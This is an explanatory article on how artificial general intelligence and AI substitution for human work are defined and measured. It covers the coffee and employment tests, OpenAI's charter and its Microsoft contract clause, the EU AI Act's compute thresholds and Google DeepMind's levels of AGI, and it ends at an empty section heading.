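# Can AI Substitute for People Across Tasks? What General Capability Means and How It Is Measured

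## What it means for a machine to substitute for a person

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human ability. Researchers disagree about what would qualify, and *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, describes AGI as a research objective with no agreed test. Much of the argument about AGI concerns the more practical question of substitution, which is whether a system can take a person's place in an activity, with a result at least as good for whoever needs it and no person doing the work alongside it. Claims about AGI often come without a definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave none when he said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

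In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a house it had not seen before. Researchers later turned his remark into a test. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the test among possible definitions of AGI. The robot has to enter an average American home, find the coffee and the coffee machine, and figure out what the buttons do.

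If a company announces that its robot can make coffee, the claim could describe many different robots, most of which would be no use to a person who wanted to stop making coffee. The robot may have done it once, in a kitchen that engineers had mapped beforehand, or it may be able to do it in any kitchen. It may be slower than a teenager or as good as a barista. It may succeed nine times in ten and spill coffee over the counter on the tenth. It may work well in the laboratory but be too expensive, or too dangerous around children, for anyone to put in a home. Someone may have programmed each step, or the robot may have learned which buttons to press by itself.

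### Five choices inside the general claim

The claim that "AI can do what people do" has the same gaps, but they are larger. Anyone who makes it has chosen, usually without saying so, which tasks count, which people set the standard, whether average results are enough or the system must also be reliable, whether success in a test is enough, and whether the system must already have the skills or can learn them on the job.

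A common definition of AGI covers every cognitive task that people can do. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) object that this leaves open "which tasks? Which people?", though a purely cognitive standard does exclude robotics. METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses the term in its briefing *AGI* to mean AI that automates nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would and can complete a complicated project lasting several months. A system could meet that standard and still fail the coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. OpenAI's charter uses the standard of "most economically valuable work", which leaves out whatever people do unpaid. Bergmann and Downie cite a criticism from Google DeepMind researchers that it also leaves out abilities whose economic value is hard to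 determine, such as artistic creativity. "Most" is also ambiguous, because most tasks by number, by hours worked and by wages paid could be quite different sets.

People vary enormously in ability, and the same person varies from skill to skill, so "human-level" is not a fixed standard. One definition requires a machine to be at least as good as a human at every skill. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, points out that the first machine to meet this definition will be far better than humans at many skills, because its skills will not all reach human level at the same time. Alternatively, a machine could be called human-level when it is competitive with a person overall, even if it is superhuman at some skills and worse than humans at others. AI Impacts notes that people do not usually use the term this way, and suspects this is because such a standard is hard to define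 meaningfully. For substitution, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise have done the work. An average adult cannot repair a small engine or examine a bank's accounts, so a machine can beat average adults at both and still be useless to a garage or a regulator.

A high average score on single steps can hide frequent failures on whole tasks. The psychologist Gary Marcus's definition of AGI, quoted by Bergmann and Downie, requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". One of the tasks he proposed as evidence is writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, which is much harder than writing good code on average. Suppose a piece of work takes 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole comes out right about 36% of the time. At 99% per step the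 figure is 82%, and to reach 99% for the whole the system needs about 99.95% per step. This model is pessimistic because careful workers, and some AI systems now, notice their mistakes and go back. A buyer therefore also needs to know how well a system catches its errors, which an average score on single steps doesn't measure.

A machine that passes a test may also not be useful. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that people who design tests for humans assume every test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. A licensing exam can be short because a human who passes it can almost certainly also understand a customer's question and remember what happened yesterday, but a machine that passes might be unable to do either. Davis adds that new technology often transforms a process instead of doing what people did, so matching human ability may be a poor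 measure of usefulness. José Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. He observes that where AI has had a large impact, people have often moved to new tasks, such as setting its goals and monitoring it. This is displacement rather than substitution as long as a person has to stay to monitor the AI. Cost also matters. AI Impacts considers a human-level machine that is arbitrarily expensive, and finds no good way to estimate how long it would take to get from there to one that might replace someone.

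The last choice concerns learning. In early 2011 IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, noted that moving its technology to insurance or call-center work would take significant reprogramming, as well as people to score the relevant data. They compared this to performing brain surgery on an employee whenever a new sort of task came up. Human recruits with a general education may work poorly at first, but within a few weeks they learn the office software, the difficult clients and the common mistakes on forms. Two systems with equal scores on the first day can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are by the sixth month. IEEE lists persistent memory and continual learning (acquiring new skills without losing old ones) among the abilities that critics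 most often say larger models alone will not supply. The ARC-AGI benchmarks go further and focus on measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

### Breadth and level are separate

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any person but can do almost nothing else, so its performance is superhuman and its generality is close to zero. Early ChatGPT would attempt a poem, a contract, a chemistry question or a short program, but a competent professional could usually have done better. According to METR's summary, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper rated it as capable in a broad range of domains but below the median skilled human in most of them. Neither product could replace an accountant, because the calculator is too narrow and early ChatGPT was not skilled enough. A system can improve in performance without becoming more general, and vice versa.

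People disagree about whether language models already amount to AGI partly because they weigh these dimensions differently. According to Bergmann and Downie, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig hold that generality is the key element and that advanced language models already have it. The DeepMind researchers argue that generality only counts together with a certain level of performance, so a model that writes unreliable code does not yet count as able to code. The DeepMind position is more useful for judging substitution, because a system that attempts any task but completes few is a poor replacement for a person.

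A long list of tasks that a system can do is some evidence of generality, but the ability to add new ones is stronger evidence. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" made by combining the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few things, mediocre at some and terrible at most, which MIRI concedes is also true of particular humans. But the Kludge AI could not add to its skills by applying what it learned in one domain to another.

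### Models, agents and harnesses

The systems now in dispute are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems at length. On its own, a model only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To make an agent, engineers put the model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next action, and the loop repeats until the work is finished. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and instructions and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input.

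A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Each score therefore measures the model and harness together. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, but an employer thinking of replacing somebody would care more about the best harness available for the job.

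IEEE mentions another weakness of benchmarks, which is that test questions can leak into the training text and a correct answer does not show how the system reached it. A third difficulty is that results are jagged, meaning that systems are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. According to OpenAI figures collected by the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. The two percentages are on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly, but few employers would expect a research mathematician to struggle with desktop tasks. One ability is a much poorer guide to related abilities in these systems than it is in people.

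### From the imitation game to the employment test

The idea of judging machines against people is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and the machine does well if the interrogator cannot. Turing forecast that a machine would play the game well by the end of the century. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing kept varying the conditions and used the game more as a thought experiment than as a plan for a laboratory trial, though later researchers adopted it as a criterion.

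The Turing test has an obvious fault as a criterion for substitution. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it establishes whether people think a machine behaves like a human being, but some human behavior is unintelligent and some intelligent behavior, such as doing large sums instantly, is inhuman. People are also easy to fool. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA program, which mostly turned a user's sentences back into questions, drew users into such intimate conversations that Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that the test's real standard is normal human behavior, errors included, and that language models were unlikely to pass because nobody needs machines that make mistakes. However, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed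 that same year. The paper's point about mistakes does apply to work, since someone who needs a tax return wants it to be correct and does not much care whether the preparer could pass for human.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a speech that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote with Allen Newell in 1957. They said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do", as quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in a catalog of AI forecasts. No such machines existed by 1985. The forecast was broad, since "any work" includes a roofer's as well as a clerk's.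 Because Simon wrote "capable", employers' reluctance to buy the machines would not have proved him wrong, but he did not specify which man the machines had to match.

The first known definition of "artificial general intelligence", in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), describes machines that can substitute for people. It covers systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Examples include managing a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud argued that people had always limited how fast a country could arm, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into wars. The paper's concern was that machines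 able to replace them would remove that limit.

Hardly anyone picked up Gubrud's term. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", and Goertzel asked friends for something less provocative. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel and Pennachin explain in the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that they preferred the phrase to "human-level intelligence" because human competence varies so much between tasks that they doubted anyone could define a human level. Goertzel has also admitted that "general" is problematic, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

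Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, kept the term "human-level" and tied it to paid jobs. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". According to the passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs would pass if they could perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. To colleagues who might complain that this was far too difficult, Nilsson replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He gave a sample of 22 occupations, which includes financial examiner, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. The sample also appears in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson 2008), with a note that it comes from a list of more than 1,500.

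Two changes make the test easier to use. Nilsson himself dropped the requirement that employers actually automate the jobs and asked only whether machines could do them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI's post suggests listing economically important jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's license. The post concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all. Davis's warning about human exams also applies here, because licensing exams assume that the candidate already has the other abilities people normally have.

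Engineers could also score well without making anything general, by building a separate machine for every occupation on the list until the fraction reached 100%. Nilsson anticipated this problem. In the passage that Adams and colleagues quote from the 2005 article, he argues against special-purpose systems and for "general-purpose, educable systems", which would start with a modest set of built-in abilities and which people could then teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

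## Definitions with legal force: OpenAI's AGI clause and the EU AI Act

Nilsson wrote the employment test for other researchers, and no money depended on its exact terms. OpenAI also began with an informal definition. The charter it published in April 2018 applies the term AGI to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the following year that definition went into a contract with Microsoft. The European Union has since put a definition of general-purpose AI into law, for a different reason and with a much lower threshold.

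### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person at every step, so the definition is at least about substitution rather than assistance. But it leaves open how much supervision is allowed. A freelancer who checks in with a client once a week is highly autonomous by most standards, while a coding agent probably isn't if an engineer has to read every change it makes. Much AI use falls between these two cases.

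Because the definition says "systems", a hundred specialized systems, each better than people at one trade, could arguably meet it together. Nilsson wanted to close this loophole in the employment test. The wording in the 2019 Microsoft contract is stricter, perhaps by accident, because it requires a single system to meet the standard alone. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

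"Outperform" means doing better, so a system that only matched good professionals would not be AGI under OpenAI's definition. It would be AGI under Fortune's (2025) paraphrase, which is doing the tasks "as well or better than a human". The charter also does not specify whether quality, speed or cost determines which performance is better. A machine translation might be slightly worse than a translator's but arrive in two seconds for less than a cent, and many customers would call that better.

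Even if "humans" means the people who now earn money from the work in question, there is a wide gap between the median mechanic and the best one. In the charter, "most" describes the work, not the people. The Reuters commentary *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* misreads this when it complains that nobody knows what "most people" means in the definition. The misreading changes the test, because beating most accountants is different from beating accountants at most of what they do.

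The most serious ambiguity is whether "most" is counted by tasks, hours or wages. In a hypothetical economy of 100 people who all work the same hours, 60 do manual work at $20 an hour and 40 do desk work at $50 an hour. A new system outperforms all 40 desk workers but can't do any of the manual work. It covers only 40% of the work by hours, but 62.5% by wages ($2,000 of every $3,200 paid), which is a majority. The share by number of tasks depends on how an analyst divides up the work. Splitting desk work into 300 tasks and manual work into 100 gives 75%, while reversing those numbers gives 25%.

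Counting by wages also means a system can stop being AGI without getting any worse. Suppose the system takes over much of the desk work and competition pushes the desk wage down to $20. Desk work then makes up only 40% of wages, so the system no longer qualifies. To avoid this, the parties would have to fix the list of work and its wages as of some date, but the charter gives no date.

The charter has no exception for physical work, so roofing and nursing count. Whether a system without a body could still pass again depends on the method of counting, as the imaginary economy shows. Fortune's paraphrase adds the word "cognitive", which excludes manual workers from the comparison and makes the standard far easier to meet. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also defines AGI more loosely than the charter, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That version doesn't mention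 work, which was the part of the charter definition that someone could at least try to measure.

It is also unclear when a system counts as outperforming people. Reuters asks whether anyone can measure this before companies deploy the system, or while laws and ethical worries limit its use. Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index now compare AI with professionals on samples of paid work, but neither existed when the two companies signed their agreement.

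OpenAI's charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying this would require someone to forecast an event that nobody could confidently identify even after it had happened. Unlike OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, however, the promise was not legally enforceable.

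### The clause in the Microsoft contract

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing power in exchange for access to its technology. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology. Reuters suggests this was probably an easy concession when AGI looked remote.

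The arrangement became more difficult as the models improved and Microsoft's investment grew to more than $13 billion. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration and the wording was loose enough to support one. OpenAI's lawyers could have made a case for measuring work by the wages paid for it, and Microsoft's lawyers could have made one for measuring it by hours worked.

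Companies in other industries have dealt with this problem. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of a hurricane or flood to outside investors. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. Issuers have since moved toward triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies likewise promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a given date. A storm can wreck a city while the wind speed at the chosen gauge stays just below the trigger, but the parties accept this because they can agree on the reading.

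### A hundred billion dollars

OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have tried something similar. In December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between them. In the passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the sum as an addition to the familiar wording about outperforming humans. On that account a system had to pass both tests, which gave Microsoft good protection against OpenAI declaring AGI early. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

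This makes sense as a contract term, because the clause existed to settle how long Microsoft could profit from OpenAI's technology. Investors who have already received everything they could claim lose little when their rights expire. The figure probably came from such a calculation, not from any view about machines. GeekWire, reporting on the Musk trial, describes a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment.

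Profit is also easy to check. Accountants have rules for computing it and auditors examine the books, so two companies can agree on the figure even if they disagree about what intelligence is. Nobody has to decide which humans to compare the system with or how to count tasks.

However, profit depends on more than what a system can do, and the number of competitors can matter as much as the system's ability. Alphabet made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, but its advertising software is not considered AGI. Conversely, if three companies each built a system that could do every job in the economy, they might compete on price until each charged barely more than the cost of its electricity and chips. None of them would make much profit, even though each system would meet nearly every definition of AGI. High interest payments, a ban on some uses or a decision to give the product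 away would also keep profits low.

The reported wording also made the profit threshold less convenient to apply. It referred to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits, which can only be forecast until the profits are earned. If OpenAI had declared AGI based on a business plan, the companies would again have had to argue over a matter of judgment, this time about sales projections.

### From an expert panel to a fixed date

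On October 28, 2025, as OpenAI restructured its for-profit business, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 regardless of the panel's verdict, and would cover models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Reuters puts that share at about 20%, so a verified declaration would eventually have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue.

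The panel kept OpenAI from judging its own case, but the experts would still have needed criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies had not announced who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. If the experts had used the charter's wording, they would have had to decide for themselves whether to measure work by tasks, hours or wages, and billions of dollars would have depended on their decision.

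The two chief executives did not agree on the concept either. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said earlier that year that the real benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10%. Altman's remark evidently did not count as a declaration under the contract. On February 27, 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved AGI remained the same. The statement did not include the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

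According to GeekWire, $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI was to come later, and one event that could require Amazon to pay it was a milestone that the companies redacted from the public filing. Some journalists guessed that the milestone was AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

Two months later, the old deal also stopped depending on AGI. Under the amendment of April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. Hayden Field (2026) of The Verge reaches the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement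 is dead* and adds that the panel is gone too, so OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

The companies dropped the clause without settling what AGI is. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach the existing contract. After trying a description of AGI, a sum of money and a panel, the companies chose terms based on calendar years. A claim about AGI by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in September 2026 therefore no longer affected what either company owed the other.

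### The European Union's lower bar

Under the October 2025 agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft's models would also be subject to limits on computing power, a cruder measure. European officials had chosen the same kind of measure a few months earlier.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other companies' products (reproduced in *General-purpose AI models* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator). The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

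This definition does not compare models with people. A model must be competent, but it need not match human performance, be autonomous or do work that anyone would pay for. Lawmakers were concerned with faults that affect many systems at once, rather than with substitution. A single model can end up inside a bank's help desk, a school's homework app and a hospital's note-taking software, and a fault in the model then appears in all of them. Breadth therefore matters more for their purpose than whether the model outperforms a person.

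Developers need to know whether the law applies to them, but "significant generality" is nearly as vague as "most economically valuable work". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, therefore count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication performed by a computer chip, and 10²³ is a one followed by 23 zeros.

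By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value in the network) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, three times the threshold. By this measure GPT-3 is general-purpose, although it came out two years before ChatGPT and could have replaced almost no one. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) cites the guidelines' example of a weather-forecasting model, which would probably not count as general-purpose however much computing power it used, because it does only one kind of task.

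The threshold is only indicative and can be wrong in both directions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model above it may exceptionally lack significant generality, while a model below it may be general enough to qualify. The Commission's experts looked at eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. PPC Land reports that training them took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, so the lowest figure was below the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had set the threshold at 10²², which the Commission then raised tenfold to 10²³. This change suggests that officials based the threshold on how many companies to regulate, rather than on a point at which they had found that models become general. Even the higher threshold covers many models. The Stack cited a 2025 count by the research group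 Epoch AI of at least 201 models above it and another 126 possibly above it.

One reason for a regulator to use training compute, even though it does not measure generality, is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and so learn its legal duties before it has a product to test. Testing for ability would be slower and easier to dispute, since a model's score depends on the choice of tasks and on the harness, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation could submit a version that did badly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason for having a clear definition. The guidelines, in a passage quoted by PPC Land, favor training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples "into a single number". This improves on counting parameters alone, because a small model can train on an enormous amount of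 text.

The proxy works tolerably well because developers of language models have generally had to use more computing power to get broader abilities. The second half of the test, about generating language, images or video, excludes large specialist models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 99* explains that models which generate content flexibly can readily take on many distinct tasks. A mistake also matters less here than in the Microsoft contract. A company that the test wrongly includes has to document its model and can argue that it is an exception, whereas a wrong decision about AGI could have moved billions of dollars between the two companies.

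The Act has a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk", set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for the basic category. Its developer then has extra duties, including evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. This tier also doesn't depend on whether the model can do a person's job.

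Compute thresholds also become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. A model trained with just under 10²³ operations today can do far more than GPT-3 could with three times as many. Orrick expects the Commission to revise the guidelines as the technology advances. Until it does, officials who want to cover a capable model below the threshold will have to argue that it shows "significant generality", a term the guidelines don't define, as Technology's Legal Edge points out.

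## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed placing AI systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of drawing a single line between AGI and everything else. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. Contracts and laws need a single line, but researchers who only want to describe progress do not. The authors took the idea from the car industry's scale for self-driving, which runs from no automation to full automation and lets people discuss a car without first agreeing on whether it drives itself.

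### The grid

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
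| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. An employer hiring a translator would use a similar standard, comparing candidates with other translators. Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but that comparison includes people who lack the skill. DALL-E 2 might have been rated a level lower if it had been compared with working illustrators.

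A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it, and may do much better on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI. That rating is now out of date, although METR still applied it to "current AI systems" in 2025.

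In addition to its five levels, the scale has a Level 0 for things that are not AI, such as calculator software. A calculator multiplies better than any human, so it belongs at Level 5 under the percentile rule. It seems to be placed at Level 0 because of how it works, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's principle that only capabilities should count.

The generality axis has two columns. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An AI that could do everything in an accountant's office and nothing else would fit neither column well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this two-way split in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead.

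### Six principles, and what they leave out

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, however it works, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It should require both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. It should be based on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The tasks should resemble those that people value in real life, including unpaid ones. Finally, the definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

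The principle about deployment avoids a problem with OpenAI's charter, which leaves unclear whether a system counts as AGI before companies put it to work. Under the principle, a system that could do a pharmacist's job would count even if the law kept it out of pharmacies. But rating a system by its potential can overstate how well it performs in practice. Morris and colleagues concede that DALL-E 2 may have been only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

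"Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks because most earlier definitions did so and because robotics lagged behind other kinds of AI. It treats physical skills as making a system more general, but not as a precondition for AGI. It allows that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks, in which case robotics could be critical to some routes to AGI. Under this definition, a system could count as a superintelligence without being able to do the work of the dishwashers and roofer's helpers on Nilsson's list. The grid also has no axis for cost.

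### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for how much a system does without a person. At Level 0, people work without AI. At Level 1, AI is a tool, like a grammar checker. At Level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when someone asks. At Level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms, like a chess program that a player trains against. At Level 4, "expert", the AI leads while a person gives feedback or does parts of the work. At Level 5, "agent", it works fully on its own.

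Better models make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people choose which level to use, and they may prefer a lower one for safety, for teaching or because they enjoy the work. Their choice affects substitution because a person remains involved at every level below the last. A law firm that uses an Expert AGI as a consultant still has a lawyer on each case, though it may need fewer lawyers. Morris and colleagues thought full autonomy would probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, but companies were selling agents well before anyone had shown that a model was that capable.

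### Placing three systems

The chess engine Stockfish is easy to classify as a Level 5 narrow system because it only plays chess, the rules determine who wins, and no human can beat it.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is also at Level 5 because it does this better than the world's top scientists. The comparison is a little odd, since biologists had mostly worked out these shapes by experiment, and predicting them was never the main part of anyone's job.

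A current frontier model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to place. Its scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld 2.0 are not percentiles of skilled adults, so an assessor would first have to collect human results. Suppose someone did this for 100 cognitive tasks and found that the model reached the 50th percentile on 88 of them, the 90th on 62 and the 99th on 35. (These numbers are invented.)

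The rating depends on the pass mark, which Morris and colleagues leave open. If "most tasks" means any majority, the model is an Expert AGI, because 62 is more than half. But they expect the eventual pass mark to be very high, though probably below 100%. The model is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80%, but only an Emerging AGI, like the chatbots of 2023, if it is 90%, a figure they give only as an example.

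A model's level also depends on who wrote the list of tasks. Suppose 80 of the 100 tasks are self-contained problems in mathematics, coding and writing, and the model reaches the 50th percentile on 95% of them. The other 20 are tasks like learning unfamiliar software or keeping track of a client's wishes for a month, and the model reaches the 50th percentile on 60% of those. It therefore passes 76 plus 12, or 88 tasks. An office manager might write a list with 40 tasks of the first kind and 60 of the second, and the same model would pass 38 plus 36, or 74. With a pass mark of 80%, the model is Competent on the first list and Emerging on the second, even if both lists were written in good faith.

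Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be required. If learning new skills were required, a model that could not do so might not count as general, however well it did overall.

### Whether the grid only moves the dispute

Disagreements about whether a system is AGI can now become disagreements about which tasks to test and what score to require. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that both questions are open. They offer no benchmark because they think the work needs many organizations and disciplines, and they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) counts their paper among the definitions that start with seemingly neutral goals, such as a common language for measuring progress. Choosing tasks that people value would be hard to do neutrally, since someone has to decide whether to include comforting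 a bereaved friend and how much it counts.

Graded claims about AGI are more informative than a yes or no. Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, objected that the model could not do some useful cognitive work, such as managing a profitable vending machine. The two sides could have agreed on every fact about the model and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* described the AI of the GPT-5.3 period as superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others, a claim people can check task by task.

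This defense works better for the detailed results than for the overall label. In the invented example, the label could be any of three levels depending on the pass mark, which is hardly better than a yes or no. But the counts of 88, 62 and 35 are the same under any pass mark, and if the next model gets 95, 80 and 50 on the same list, it has clearly improved. Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish this mixture of levels in each model's documentation. An employer could then look up the tasks that matter to the business and ignore the label.

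### Ten faculties instead of a list of tasks

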